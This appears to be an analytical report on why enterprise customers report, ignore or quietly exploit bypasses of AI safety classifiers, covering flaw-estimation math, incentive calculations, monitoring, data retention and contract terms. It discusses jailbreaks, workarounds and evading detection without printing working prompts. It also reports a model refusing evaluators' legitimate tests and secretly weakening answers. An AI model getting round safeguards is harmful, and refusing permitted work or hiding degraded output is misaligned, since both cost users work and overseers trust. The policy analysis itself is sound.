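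In another experiment, Theodoro repeatedly shut down parts of the logging system and estimated the number of missing actions from the overlap between the surviving records. When these included a record of the data's final state, the estimate's 95% range contained the true number in 269 of 277 runs, not counting 23 faulty ones. With the activity logs alone, it did so in only 10. The customer normally has this record of the final state, but the provider does not. The experiment used a single test system that replayed recorded sessions, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere.

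Logs also record failures that nobody provoked on purpose. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that most safety research assumes an attacker, although ordinary users also trigger harmful answers by accident. They consider an accidental failure probably worse than one an attacker provokes, even when the content is identical. Logs contain the real requests of ordinary users, whom a red team can only imitate.

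The provider's one advantage here is that it can look for misuse spread over many customers' accounts.

### Staff whose legitimate work is blocked

When a classifier blocks an employee's request, the employer can find out who made it and why. If the employee rewords the request and gets an answer, the employer can also judge whether that answer was harmless in context. The provider usually sees only the requests, and a series of reworded requests looks much like an attacker searching for a bypass.

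Gehrmann and colleagues measured how often safeguards might wrongly flag legitimate questions in finance. Subject experts wrote 649 ordinary business questions, none of which should have been flagged. At default settings, the four classifiers flagged at most 0.5% of them. After the researchers expanded the classifiers' instructions to cover financial risks, Google's ShieldGemma caught 35% of the unsafe inputs, up from 10%, but it also flagged 32.8% of the ordinary questions.

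Much lower rates can still be a burden. Gehrmann and colleagues give the example of a classifier that wrongly flags 1% of requests in a company where one request in 10,000 is malicious. It blocks about 100 harmless requests for every malicious one. Employees there would soon learn that a block is nearly always a mistake and that it makes sense to reword the request and try again.

Customers probably find many narrow bypasses this way, though there seems to be no public data on how many. Even Amazon's bypass relied on requests that any programmer might have made.

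### Which customers test

Nobody seems to have published a sound survey of how many deployers test their AI products. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* covers the Singapore pilot, in which 17 deployers from ten industries worked with 16 testing firms. Because every deployer in the pilot was there to test, its figures show how companies test but not how many do. The deployers cared most about accuracy, compliance with the rules for their use, and harmful content. They rarely used ready-made benchmarks, except to check public-facing products for harmful content. Most wrote test questions for their own product, and many added adversarial red teaming or simulations of unusual cases.

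Even with expert help, the participants found it hard to decide what to test, and specialists had to take part at every stage. In AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?*, Nicolas Miailhe of the testing firm PRISM Eval complains about the cost and complexity for "actors who cannot rely on deep LLM expertise or large security budgets". His firm sells such tests, so it gains if companies believe they need help, but the complaint is plausible because most companies that license a model have no red team.

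Many tests also examine the product rather than the model. The pilot's rules required this, and the OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026) describes the same focus in the permanent scheme. A failure in such a test may come from the customer's own instructions or filters, which the provider cannot repair. The customer would have to reproduce the failure without the rest of the product to be sure that the provider's safeguard was at fault.

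The published cases are not a fair sample of what customers find. Bloomberg and Microsoft have research departments that publish papers, and the Singapore scheme accepts only applications that will teach its organisers something new. A company that finds an embarrassing flaw in its own product has little reason to write about it. Studies also examine some weaknesses less than others. Bloomberg's participants were reluctant to try offensive or discriminatory language, so only 10 of the 5,898 unsafe inputs were in the discrimination category.

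### What a second group of testers adds

A provider that has already tested a model can measure what its customers' findings add by counting the flaws that its own tests missed. It can also use the overlap between its list of flaws and the customers' list to estimate how many flaws nobody has found yet.

Biologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to count animals. They catch some, mark them and let them go, and later see how many of a second catch carry marks. If most do, the population is small. Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues (2004), in *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, date its first use in software inspection to 1992. Briand, El Emam and colleagues (1997), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, give the basic formula, in which *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers that the two groups find, *m* is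 the number they share and *N* is the estimated total:

*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

Suppose the provider finds 40 flaws and customers find 30, including 12 that the provider also found. The provider has then found 40% of the flaws on the customers' list. If that list is a fair sample of all flaws, the provider has found about 40% of the total, which is therefore about 100 (40 × 30 / 12). Together the two groups know of 58 flaws, including 18 that only customers found, which leaves an estimated 42 unknown.

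The estimate is rough because it depends heavily on the overlap. With 24 shared flaws instead of 12, the estimated total would be 50, and only four would be unknown. Chapman's version of the formula, which corrects for small numbers, gives a total of about 97 in the original example, with a 95% range of roughly 65 to 129.

The formula also assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find. If some are much easier than others, both groups will find the easy ones, the overlap will grow and the estimate will come out too low. The following invented figures produce exactly the same two lists as before, but from a model with 180 flaws:

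| | Flaws that exist | Provider finds | Customers find | Both find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy flaws | 30 | 20 | 15 | 10 |
| Hard flaws | 150 | 20 | 15 | 2 |
| Total | 180 | 40 | 30 | 12 |

The estimate is still 100 flaws, with 42 unknown, but 122 are actually unknown, and 117 of those are hard ones. Applied to each row separately, the formula gives the correct totals of 30 for the easier flaws and 150 for the hard ones. *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, by Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, proposes a similar correction, which Briand and colleagues describe as grouping defects by how many inspectors found them. But the estimate for hard flaws then depends on only two shared flaws. One more would lower it from 150 to 100, and one fewer would raise it to 300.

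Briand and colleagues tested methods for estimating the total number of defects in a document from the defects each inspector found. They used data from professionals at a NASA centre who had inspected requirements documents with a known number of defects. The methods tended to underestimate the total. With fewer than four inspectors, none was accurate enough, and the shortfall could be large. Comparing one provider's findings with those of one pool of customers involves only two lists, so it may also underestimate the number of weaknesses.

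The same bias probably affects jailbreaks. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that hand-written jailbreaks circulate widely on online forums, so a provider's red team and a customer's engineers may be trying the same published tricks. Conversely, if the provider concentrates on cyberattacks and biology while customers test financial advice, the lists will hardly overlap and the estimate will be too high.

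Readers cannot detect such errors from the result alone. Theodoro, who used the method to estimate missing log entries, simulated logs that were a fifth more likely to lose an action if the final record could not show it either. The 95% range then contained the true number in only 19% of trials, yet it was barely wider than before.

Matching the two lists is also difficult. When Theodoro paired log entries by what they described instead of by an exact identifier, the estimated range contained the true value in 40% of trials on one set of tasks, compared with 95% when the identifiers were exact. Jailbreaks have no exact identifier, and two differently worded prompts may exploit the same weakness or different ones. If three of the 12 flaws counted as shared in the example were actually different, the estimate would rise from 100 to 133. Both groups would also have to test the same version of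 the safeguards, because retraining a classifier removes some flaws and may add others.

Some evidence suggests that different people rarely find the same flaw in ordinary software. *SoK* (2026), a review of language models in vulnerability research, cites an estimate that others rediscover only about 5.7% of privately held, unpatched flaws each year. Customers who copy tricks from a forum will duplicate each other's findings far more often. But if the harder jailbreaks are rediscovered as rarely as software flaws, a customer that finds one may be the only party that knows about it for some time.

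## Why a customer reports a weakness, stays silent or uses it

A customer that finds a gap in a model's safeguards can report it, keep quiet about it or exploit it. Companies rarely explain such decisions in public, so the best way to understand them is to look at what the company stands to gain or lose from each choice. A simple calculation makes the choices easier to compare, although no company could put exact figures on every term.

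### Reporting or staying silent

In this calculation, staying silent has a value of zero, and the values of reporting the weakness and using it are relative to that. All values are illustrative, and amounts of money are in thousands of dollars.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *h* | Harm the customer itself expects if the weakness stays | 200 |
| *q* | Chance that a report gets the weakness fixed | 0.5 |
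| *b* | Credit and goodwill from reporting | 20 |
| *c* | Cost of reporting | 40 |
| *r* | Expected loss from stricter safeguards or lost access | 100 |

A report brings in *b* and prevents, on average, *qh* of harm. It costs *c* + *r*. Reporting therefore beats silence when:

*b* + *qh* > *c* + *r*

With the values in the table, the left side is 20 + 0.5 × 200 = 120 and the right side is 140. Reporting would leave the customer $20,000 worse off, so it stays silent. If reporting cost 10 instead of 40, the right side would be 110 and reporting would leave the customer $10,000 better off. A clear reporting form and a quick reply might reduce the cost that much.

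Reporting a weakness mostly takes staff time. Engineers have to reproduce the failure outside the company's own product, and lawyers have to check whether the contract allowed the test. The weakness itself often does the customer little harm, because many jailbreaks would mostly hurt someone else. A retailer, for example, loses nothing if the model it uses also helps a criminal break into a hospital.

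Customers can lose a great deal when safeguards become stricter or they lose access to a model. After Amazon's report on Claude Fable 5, every customer lost the model for a time and got it back with stricter safeguards. According to the Miami Herald, a spokesperson confirmed that the cutoff affected AWS itself. Few customers would have expected this from a report about one bypass, but those that find a weakness now have reason to consider that reporting it could have similar results, even if they tell only the provider.

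The formula treats *r* as separate from *q*, but a provider normally tightens its safeguards only if it acts on the report. Suppose the whole loss comes from the fix, and call the size of that loss *R*, so that *r* = *qR*. The condition becomes:

*b* + *q*(*h* − *R*) > *c*

If the fix would cost the customer more than the weakness does, the customer is less willing to report it to a more responsive provider. In the example, *R* and *h* are both 200, so the chance of a fix doesn't affect the decision, and the customer only compares credit with the cost of reporting. A provider that wants to hear from such customers must make its fixes more precise as well as faster.

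The value of *q* also depends on who else knows. If a hundred companies have noticed the same gap and one of them will probably report it, each can stay silent and still benefit from the fix, but if they all reason this way, none will report it. A customer that is probably the only one to have found the gap cannot rely on others to report it, but it may also expect less harm because it thinks attackers will not find the gap soon.

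The customer's calculation leaves out harm to outsiders. Suppose the weakness would also cause $5 million of expected harm to people with no connection to the customer. A report with an even chance of success would save them $2.5 million on average, but the customer would stay silent to save itself $20,000. The customer will consider their losses only if its managers care about these people, or if the law, a contract or bad publicity makes it pay.

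The sum also omits the cost to other customers. If the fix wrongly blocked work worth $600 at each of 10,000 companies, it would cost them $6 million, more than the $5 million of harm it prevented. A report that benefits the customer who makes it may therefore leave everyone else worse off, particularly if the provider responds with a classifier that blocks a lot of legitimate work.

### When quiet use pays

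The third choice is to use the weakness and tell nobody. Let *v* be the value of doing so to the customer, *d* the chance of detection and *p* the penalty. The customer gains more by using the weakness than by staying silent and not using it when *v* > *d* × *p*.

Suppose a report is worth $10,000 to the customer, *v* is 150, *d* is 0.1 and *p* is 1,000. The expected penalty is $100,000, so quiet use is worth $50,000, which is more than reporting. If the chance of detection doubles to 0.2, the expected penalty rises to $200,000, quiet use loses $50,000 and reporting becomes the best choice. Quiet use and reporting are worth the same at a detection rate of 14%. Customers don't know the real rate that precisely, so they act on a guess about how closely the provider is watching.

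A bypass is worth only what it adds to the help a customer can get openly. Weaker models could do the tasks in Amazon's report, so a company that needed only those tasks would have gained very little by tricking Fable 5 into doing them. A bypass becomes more tempting when the strongest model can do something the others cannot.

A customer can also use a weakness for a few months and then report it. The customer would gain most of the value and get some credit for reporting it, but everyone else would remain exposed during those months.

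### Conflicts of interest

Rivalry, investment in the provider and favour with a government can all affect the decision, but the formula has no separate term for any of them. All three may have mattered to Amazon, though they are not all reasons for the same choice.

Amazon had a lot of money at stake in Anthropic's success. By June 2026 it had invested $13 billion and planned to invest up to $20 billion more, according to GeekWire. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026) puts the amount invested at $18 billion by October. Quartr's *Amazon (AMZN) Q2 2026 earnings summary* (2026) lists a $53.4 billion gain from Anthropic in the same quarter as the report on Fable 5, when Amazon's total net income was $62.6 billion. After Anthropic's planned share offering, Amazon should own 14.7% of the company, generally without votes, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing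 Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026).

Amazon also supplies Anthropic and sells its models. Anthropic trains and runs its models partly on Amazon's own chips, as The Decoder notes, and has committed to spend at least $110 billion on AWS by April 2036. Cloud marketplaces, including Amazon's, brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. A customer with these ties loses money when the provider's best model goes offline, but it would probably lose far more if criminals used that model in a disastrous attack. In the formula, such ties raise both the harm from leaving the weakness in place and the loss from reporting it, so they don't show whether Amazon should have favored reporting it.

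Rivalry could push a company towards reporting. Amazon has its own Nova models and is developing AI agents that find and repair software vulnerabilities, a use for which Anthropic heavily markets Claude. Gizmodo's *Why Would Amazon’s CEO Try to Kneecap Anthropic by Tattling to Trump?* suggests another possible motive. Soon after Amazon promised more money for infrastructure, Anthropic reportedly committed $200 billion to Google's cloud and arranged to rent a data centre from SpaceX. The article speculates that Amazon may have been warning its partner. But it also questions whether Amazon sees Anthropic as a rival or could gain much from a short interruption, and it offers no evidence of what Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, intended.

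Amazon's known conduct fits several motives. Jassy reportedly told the Treasury Secretary that he was worried about every company's most advanced models, which makes it less likely that he meant to single out one competitor. Amazon's red team then helped improve the safeguards. Either a sincere concern about security or a wish to start selling the model again would explain that help.

Any large company that sells to public agencies, as Amazon does, may report a weakness to win favour with the government. A person familiar with the dispute told Axios that the order amounted to "a de-facto licensing regime" and that companies would not defy the White House. If other companies share that view, they may gain goodwill by taking a finding to officials and may fear the consequences of withholding one.

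A provider that receives a report can repair the classifier quietly. Telling a government makes a fix more likely, but the government, which can force the provider to act, may also withdraw the model from everyone. A company that fears losing access would therefore normally go to the provider first, unless it expected the provider to ignore the report.

A finding can be true even if the company reporting it has mixed motives, and Anthropic could check Amazon's claims by running the same tasks. But outsiders cannot check findings that a company keeps to itself. While publishing only accurate reports, an investor could publicise a weakness in a rival's model and say nothing about one in a model it partly owns.

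Employees of an ordinary customer can also have different interests. At a bank, the security department may want to report a bypass that the programmers rely on. The engineer who found it may get no credit and may have to explain why they kept rewording a blocked request. A report can also reveal to the provider what the bank uses the model for. If a customer sells a product built on the model, admitting that the safeguards failed may alarm its own clients.

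### Kinds of quiet use

The mildest kind of quiet use is a workaround for a legitimate task. An employee rewords a blocked request, gets the answer and carries on working. Safeguards do block legitimate work, which gives people a motive to do this. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes several independent organisations that could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. On one programming benchmark, ProgramBench, this happened with every task. These professional testers had a good reason to ask, but the article doesn't show that any of them got around the safeguards.

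Workarounds are probably common in companies whose programmers are often blocked, though this is an inference from the incentives. Amazon's bypass is not an example, because the company was testing deliberately and reported the result. Most workarounds are unlikely to do much harm, since they only let through requests in the safety margin, which are probably harmless. But the provider does not learn that its classifier is too strict, and a method that employees share for harmless work may eventually reach someone with worse intentions.

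Some people build a product on a bypass and sell it. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* that a Russian-speaking cybercriminal offered a tool for finding weaknesses in websites that relied on jailbroken Claude models and an access key bought for $4 from an unauthorised reseller. He was not an enterprise customer, so his case is weak evidence of how licensed companies behave.

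A licensed software company could do something similar, perhaps without meaning to. It might add instructions to its users' requests because they reduce refusals, and never ask why they work. Its clients would then unknowingly depend on a bypass. Such a product can earn far more than a single workaround, but it is riskier. All of its traffic follows the same pattern, which makes it easier to notice, and the provider could break the product overnight by retraining a classifier, even without identifying the company.

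A company can also copy a model's abilities through distillation, which involves collecting a very large number of the model's answers. This may not require a jailbreak, because each question can be acceptable on its own. The misuse comes from the number of questions and their purpose, so the weakness is in the provider's monitoring.

The closest figures on licensed organisations concern a related practice, using Claude to develop competing models, which Anthropic's terms forbid customers to do. Fable 5 launched with hidden safeguards that made it less effective at this work. The Fable 5 system card, as Willison (2026) quotes it, estimated that these safeguards would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. This is a forecast of interventions, not a count of violations, and it does not cover distillation, for which the system card describes separate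 safeguards.

WinBuzzer (2026) describes the hidden safeguards as a defence against distillation. It reports that Anthropic apologised within days, after researchers objected that secretly weakened answers could distort their evaluations, and that suspicious requests would now go visibly to Opus 4.8. Knowing that they have hit a limit helps honest customers, but it also helps copiers adjust their next request and try again.

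There is little public evidence about licensed enterprises quietly engaging in any of these practices, but such use could be common and still go unreported. A company that profits from a bypass has no reason to disclose it, and a provider that catches a valued customer may prefer to settle the matter privately.

It can also be hard for a provider to tell who is responsible for misuse, which it needs to know before it punishes anyone. Anthropic says some of the misuse it has seen involved stolen enterprise credentials. Suspicious traffic from a bank's account may therefore come from the bank, an employee acting alone or an outsider with stolen credentials.

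### Monitoring and the 30-day rule

Anthropic's 30-day storage rule makes detection more likely, because automated systems can compare requests over time. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave the example of somebody who asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. A filter cannot connect the two without a record of the first conversation.

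The rule works better against some kinds of quiet use than others. Someone copying the model or running a product built on a bypass has to send many requests over a long time, and stored records can expose the pattern. An employee who rewords a debugging request twice leaves little evidence. Anthropic designed its enterprise monitoring to detect serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberattack or biological capabilities, so it may miss a small workaround even when the records are complete.

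This deterrent troubled many customers because it required Anthropic to store everyone's records to catch a few offenders. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* explains that the rule overrode zero-retention agreements companies had negotiated, with no way to opt out. Customers could keep their old terms only by staying with older models. Microsoft restricted its staff's use of the new models, according to CX Today.

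Regulated companies had practical objections as well as a general wish for privacy. When a new supplier holds their data, they may have to notify all their clients and change their contracts. Rules can also limit who may read privileged legal papers, non-public information or drug safety reports, and an Anthropic reviewer would not normally be allowed to. The GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, covers personal data and allows storage that has a lawful basis and a limited purpose, so CX Today is too sweeping when it writes that storing proprietary data violates the law. Still, a hospital or bank may find the storage hard to justify.

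Retention can also deter legitimate customers more than criminals, who have no confidentiality to protect when they use a stolen key. A law firm that takes confidentiality seriously may stop using the model altogether.

In an August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic predicted that its data retention rule would be unpopular and could seriously damage its business if competitors did not follow. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists data retention among the reasons for the company's slower growth in the third quarter, when revenue rose by 45% to $16.8 billion. It also mentions unpopular Opus models and strong competition from OpenAI, so it is impossible to tell how many customers left or held back because of retention alone.

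### Who receives the warnings

Thirty days' storage is still the default for Anthropic's most capable models, but customers have more alternatives than they did in June. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, eligible companies can temporarily return to zero retention for their internal business applications. The other alternative is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which keeps the records in the customer's own cloud account. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, reports that the system entered public beta in November. Each warning reaches the customer's security team as a file called a Safety Case, which contains neither prompts nor answers.

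Warning the employer works well against an employee who acts without permission. The employer can read the full records and has a strong reason to stop someone who is endangering the company. It may catch more of this misuse than Anthropic could, because its security team can ask the employee what they were doing.

The arrangement is much weaker when the company itself approves of the bypass, because the company then receives the warning about a bypass it benefits from. A customer quoted in Anthropic's announcement welcomed "control of what's done after something that might exceed a safeguard is detected". A bank with strict confidentiality rules could reasonably want that control, but it would also let a less scrupulous company read the warning and do nothing. In the example above, halving the chance of detection from 20% to 10% was enough to make quietly using the weakness the best choice.

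Some protection remains because Anthropic's classifiers still check each request as it arrives. During the temporary return to zero retention, the company's usage policy and enforcement systems continue to apply to all traffic, and it can withdraw the arrangement in response to misuse. Under its older zero-retention agreements, Anthropic kept its safety classifiers' results but not the conversations. Such results could show that an account was triggering an unusual number of blocks, though not whether the user had a good reason.

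OpenAI's Private Safety Processing seems to leave more of the detection to the provider. According to Axios, it sends OpenAI a narrowly defined safety signal without exposing the prompts or answers behind it. A company that condoned a bypass could not count on being the only one to learn of the warning. But customers have to trust that the signal really is narrow.

The cloud company may also influence what a customer does about a weakness. For customers on Bedrock, Amazon operates Anthropic's new safeguards and the data never leaves Amazon's environment, although neither company's staff can read the conversations. Amazon therefore runs the misuse monitoring for a model that it also sells and uses, made by a company that it competes with and partly owns.

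### Account loss and verified access

Detection deters a customer only if it has unpleasant consequences. Losing its account may well hurt a customer more than the formal penalties in its contract. A company that has built its main product on Claude could go out of business if it lost access, whereas one that already uses several providers can move its work elsewhere within days or weeks. A very large customer also has less reason to believe that Anthropic would suspend it. Anthropic would lose little by suspending a start-up, but it would find it hard to cut off a cloud company that hosts its models and brings in a large share of its sales.

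Verified access makes a bypass less valuable, because a security team that can get permission to use a less restricted model has little reason to trick the restricted one. Suppose approval covers most of what the customer in the example wanted, so the value of quiet use falls from $150,000 to $50,000. At a detection rate of 10%, the expected penalty is still $100,000, so quiet use now loses the customer $50,000, even though the provider monitors no more closely than before.

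Through approval, the provider also learns who is asking and why. Ordinary security work then looks less suspicious, and the provider can more easily follow up on unusual requests from an approved team. The customers most skilled at finding bypasses are often security companies, which are also among the most likely to qualify.

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program still leaves gaps, especially for Bedrock customers and for firms that do security work for clients. A consultancy waiting for approval has the same reason to look for a workaround as before. Approving more users also adds risk, because each one has credentials that a thief could steal and use to reach a model with fewer safeguards.

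A less restrictive classifier also gives customers less reason to use workarounds, and they don't have to apply for it. When Anthropic allowed Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities in source code, programmers who had been rewording such requests no longer needed to. The same change helps attackers, so Anthropic can use this method only for tasks it is willing to let everyone perform.

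## What contracts let customers test and disclose

Before a customer reports a weakness, its lawyers have to check whether the contract allowed the test that found it. Very large customers negotiate their own contracts, which are rarely public, so outsiders do not know what Anthropic's contract with Amazon allows. Most others accept standard terms, which generally forbid bypassing safeguards without permission, even though they also make customers responsible for using the model safely.

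### Bypassing safeguards

Anthropic's basic contract is its *Commercial Terms of Service*, and customers must also follow its *Usage Policy*. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' legal terms, has a page on each. *Anthropic Commercial Terms* lists the June 17, 2025 version as still current in October 2026, and *Anthropic API Usage Policy* gives November 12, 2026 as the effective date of the latest version. The policy bans users from intentionally bypassing guardrails, for example by jailbreaking, "without prior authorization from Anthropic". The ban also covers people who use Claude through a cloud company or another firm's product.

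OpenAI's May 2025 agreement forbade customers to bypass "any protective measures or safety mitigations". The current commercial agreement, which took effect on January 1, 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), very probably has the same wording, because the version for US federal agencies, which the government approved on April 30, 2026, does. The ban is fairly new, as the restrictions in OpenAI's earlier *Business Terms* covered model theft and competing models but did not mention safety measures.

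The December 2024 version of Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy forbids users from bypassing safety filters, though Google may make exceptions for educational or scientific purposes. Google Cloud's *Abuse monitoring* confirms that the company checks cloud customers' use against this policy. Microsoft's Customer Agreement, as of 2025, has an older, broader rule against working around "any technical limitations" in its products.

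Amazon Bedrock customers accept the model maker's terms when they use its model. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* repeats Anthropic's restrictions on copying and competing use. Customers must also follow AWS's Responsible AI Policy, last updated on January 13, 2025, which forbids intentionally circumventing safety filters.

The providers differ more in how they treat outputs and suspension:

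| Provider | Training other AI models on outputs | Suspension for a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Needs authorisation | On reasonable belief, with notice if practicable |
| OpenAI | No competing models, but private classifiers are allowed | Possible without notice if necessary |
| Google Cloud | No competing models | Usually after 24 hours to correct the breach |
| Amazon Bedrock | The model maker's terms apply | If the customer will not comply |
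| Microsoft | Needs permission | Only as far as necessary, usually with notice |

The rules on outputs can affect a customer's defences. A bank that has collected thousands of harmful answers through red-teaming might want to train a filter on them. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement allows this if the bank doesn't share the filter, whereas Anthropic requires the bank to ask first. Anthropic's policy also forbids users to circumvent other platforms' guardrails, so a customer that uses Claude to attack another provider's model may breach both companies' terms.

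All five providers restrict reverse engineering, which means working out from a finished product how its maker built it. OpenAI's definition includes attempts to steal a model or discover its "underlying components". Sending a few prompts to see whether a classifier blocks them probably doesn't count, but a systematic attempt to map what it blocks might. Anthropic doesn't define the term.

### Publishing results

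Anthropic's and OpenAI's contracts both treat a customer's prompts, and the answers to them, as the customer's own confidential information, so a customer can describe its own test without revealing anything the provider told it in confidence. If the provider replies with details of how a classifier works or when a fix will arrive, the customer probably has to keep those secret. Both contracts let a customer disclose such details where the law requires it, but neither makes an exception for voluntarily warning a government.

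The clause also binds Anthropic, which may share a customer's confidential information only with its employees, agents and advisers unless the law requires more. That could conflict with its promise to notify officials of significant jailbreaks if the notification includes a customer's prompts. Anthropic could instead describe the technique in general terms, since its contract lets it use any feedback a customer volunteers.

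OpenAI's May 2025 agreement also forbids either party from making public statements about their relationship without written permission. A customer might therefore be free to publish a bypass but need permission to say that it found the bypass as a customer.

AWS and Google Cloud have long let customers publish benchmark results if they include everything a reader needs to repeat the test. For a jailbreak, this would mean publishing the working prompts, which a responsible finder should avoid. The companies presumably wrote this rule with speed and cost in mind, and a customer could argue that a jailbreak is not a benchmark.

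Google Cloud has stricter publication rules for previews of new AI products. Its *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* allow customers to use the previews only for evaluation and testing, and prohibit them from showing the output to third parties unless Google agrees in writing.

### Suspension and liability

Providers can suspend a customer without proving a breach. Anthropic can do so if it reasonably believes the customer is violating its policy, and it accepts no liability for the customer's losses. It can also end the contract for any reason with 30 days' notice. A promise not to punish testers would therefore do little to protect customers unless it also limited these powers.

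A breach can also be expensive. Anthropic's customers must cover third parties' claims that arise from a violation of the Usage Policy, and the contract sets no upper limit. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement makes customers who break its usage rules liable for indirect losses such as lost profits. It normally limits their total liability to a year's payments, but the limit does not apply to wilful misconduct, and a lawyer could argue that deliberately bypassing safeguards qualifies.

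### The trap for careful customers

Anthropic makes customers responsible for judging whether the model's answers suit their purpose and for ensuring that any AI agents they build comply with the Usage Policy. If a hospital uses Claude in a chatbot that explains treatments to patients, its staff can freely ask it ordinary questions. But to learn whether a determined patient could get around the model's safeguards, they have to try it themselves, which Anthropic's policy forbids without authorisation.

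The policy makes an exception for security research on systems that the customer owns or operates. The hospital may own its chatbot without owning the safeguards inside Claude. The exception also applies only to the section on breaking into computers, while the ban on jailbreaking is in a different section, on abuse of Anthropic's platform.

Employees who find a weakness by accident are in a better position, because the policy forbids only intentional bypasses. Anthropic also says that running into a block is not in itself a violation. But one surprising answer could be a fluke, and to find out, the employee has to repeat the request deliberately. A useful report therefore nearly always requires a test that the policy forbids.

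Microsoft's terms have contained a similar tension. As of 2024, its code of conduct for the Azure OpenAI service required customers to test their applications thoroughly for undesirable behaviour. Microsoft also promised to defend these customers in copyright cases only if they had run tests such as red teaming. A customer could reasonably read these requirements as permission to test, but would still not know when testing became working around a technical limitation.

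Providers have good reason to ban jailbreaking, because if every business account had a right to do it, criminals could open one and claim to be testing. Providers gain little by punishing a paying customer for an honest report, so the ban may rarely cause trouble. But a cautious legal department will follow the written terms, and may tell the engineers to stop testing or to keep quiet about what they found.

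### Where permission exists

A safe harbour is a promise not to take legal or account action against people who test in good faith under stated rules. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* called AI companies' practices on independent testing "inconsistent, opaque, and burdensome". Researchers had to either wait for access programmes that did not respond or risk losing their accounts. The study behind the brief covered models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2, so its comparison of companies is out of date, but losing an account is still a serious risk for customers.

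A customer can ask Anthropic for authorisation to test, or join its bounty for cyber jailbreaks, though the bounty may require the customer to keep its findings secret. That bounty would not help the hospital, which is worried about medical advice. The Cyber Verification Program does not solve the problem either, because it loosens some safeguards without giving customers permission to attack the rest. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* also allow the company to withdraw access to such programmes, with only as much notice as each programme's own terms provide.

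Google's general terms forbid jailbreaking except in its authorised safety and bug-testing programmes, according to ConductAtlas. These terms are separate from the Google Cloud contract that most enterprise customers sign.

In its undated *Sharing & publication policy*, OpenAI welcomes publications about weaknesses in its models and asks researchers to report safety problems immediately. But its May 2025 agreement bans bypassing safety measures, and the agreement takes priority if the two conflict. OpenAI has also invited selected safety researchers to test models before release. Under its *Early Access Terms* (2024), they could use the models only for safety research, and OpenAI could end their access.

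A provider's permission also may not bind the cloud company that hosts the model. An older version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* explains that AWS may ask customers about suspected violations of its own terms or the model maker's, and may suspend customers that are unwilling or unable to comply. A Bedrock customer with Anthropic's written authorisation could show it to AWS, but getting both companies' agreement before testing would be safer.

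### Oracle and the cloud companies

Software companies have had the same argument with their customers. In August 2015 Oracle's chief security officer, Mary Ann Davidson, published a blog post titled "No, You Really Can't". She complained that customers and their consultants were analysing Oracle's code for security flaws and sending in long reports, many full of false alarms. She reminded them that Oracle's licence forbade reverse engineering. Oracle would fix any real flaw a customer found this way but would not credit the customer.

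Security experts criticised the post heavily, and Oracle took it down within about a day. Edward Screven, an Oracle executive, said it did not reflect the company's beliefs or its relationship with its customers. But Oracle kept the ban in its licence, so customers had little more than his statement to rely on.

Davidson reasonably complained about poor reports, and AI providers would face the same problem if thousands of customers sent in every odd answer. But her own figures weaken her case. She wrote that Oracle found 87% of its vulnerabilities itself, outside researchers found about 3%, and customers found the rest. That means customers found roughly 10%, about three times as many as the researchers, even though their licence discouraged them from looking.

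Cloud companies took a more permissive approach. They used to require approval before a customer ran a penetration test on the systems it rented from them, but Microsoft dropped this requirement in 2017 and AWS dropped it for a list of common services in 2019. Customers must still follow published rules, which forbid flooding the service with traffic or touching other customers' data and require customers to report any flaw they find in the cloud company's own systems.

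This permission suits AI models less well. A customer that breaks into its own rented server has usually found a mistake in its own set-up, which affects nobody else. But all customers share a model's safeguards, so a bypass that one customer finds will probably work for the others.

One of Microsoft's rules is closer to the AI case. Customers may try to break out of the software container that separates them from others on a shared service, but if they succeed, they must stop immediately and tell Microsoft. This lets customers test a barrier that protects everyone, while limiting the danger if they get through it.

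### What European financial firms can demand

Banks, insurers and other financial firms in the European Union (EU) can ask for more because the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires them to. The act, which has applied since January 17, 2025, sets some of the terms of their contracts with technology suppliers. If a service supports a critical or important function, the contract must let the firm, an auditor it appoints and its supervisor inspect the supplier. The supplier must also cooperate in the firm's threat-led penetration tests, in which testers imitate real attackers against live systems. Supervisors require selected firms to run these tests at least every three years.

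Suppliers can limit the disruption from customers' audits and tests. If one firm's audit would affect other clients, the firm and the supplier can agree on another form of assurance. Several firms can also share a penetration test.

It is less clear how far these rights reach when a bank uses Claude through Bedrock. Amazon is plainly a supplier, but Anthropic could be a second supplier or Amazon's subcontractor. The customer accepts Anthropic's terms directly, and under the *Service Specific Terms* Anthropic processes the data from its most capable models on the customer's behalf, even when a cloud company hosts them. The distinction may not matter much for audits, because a 2025 EU regulation supplementing DORA requires a subcontractor that supports a critical function to grant the same inspection rights as the main supplier. In either case the bank needs these rights in writing, and Anthropic's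 standard Commercial Terms do not include them. If the bank cannot get them, it should not use the model for a critical function.

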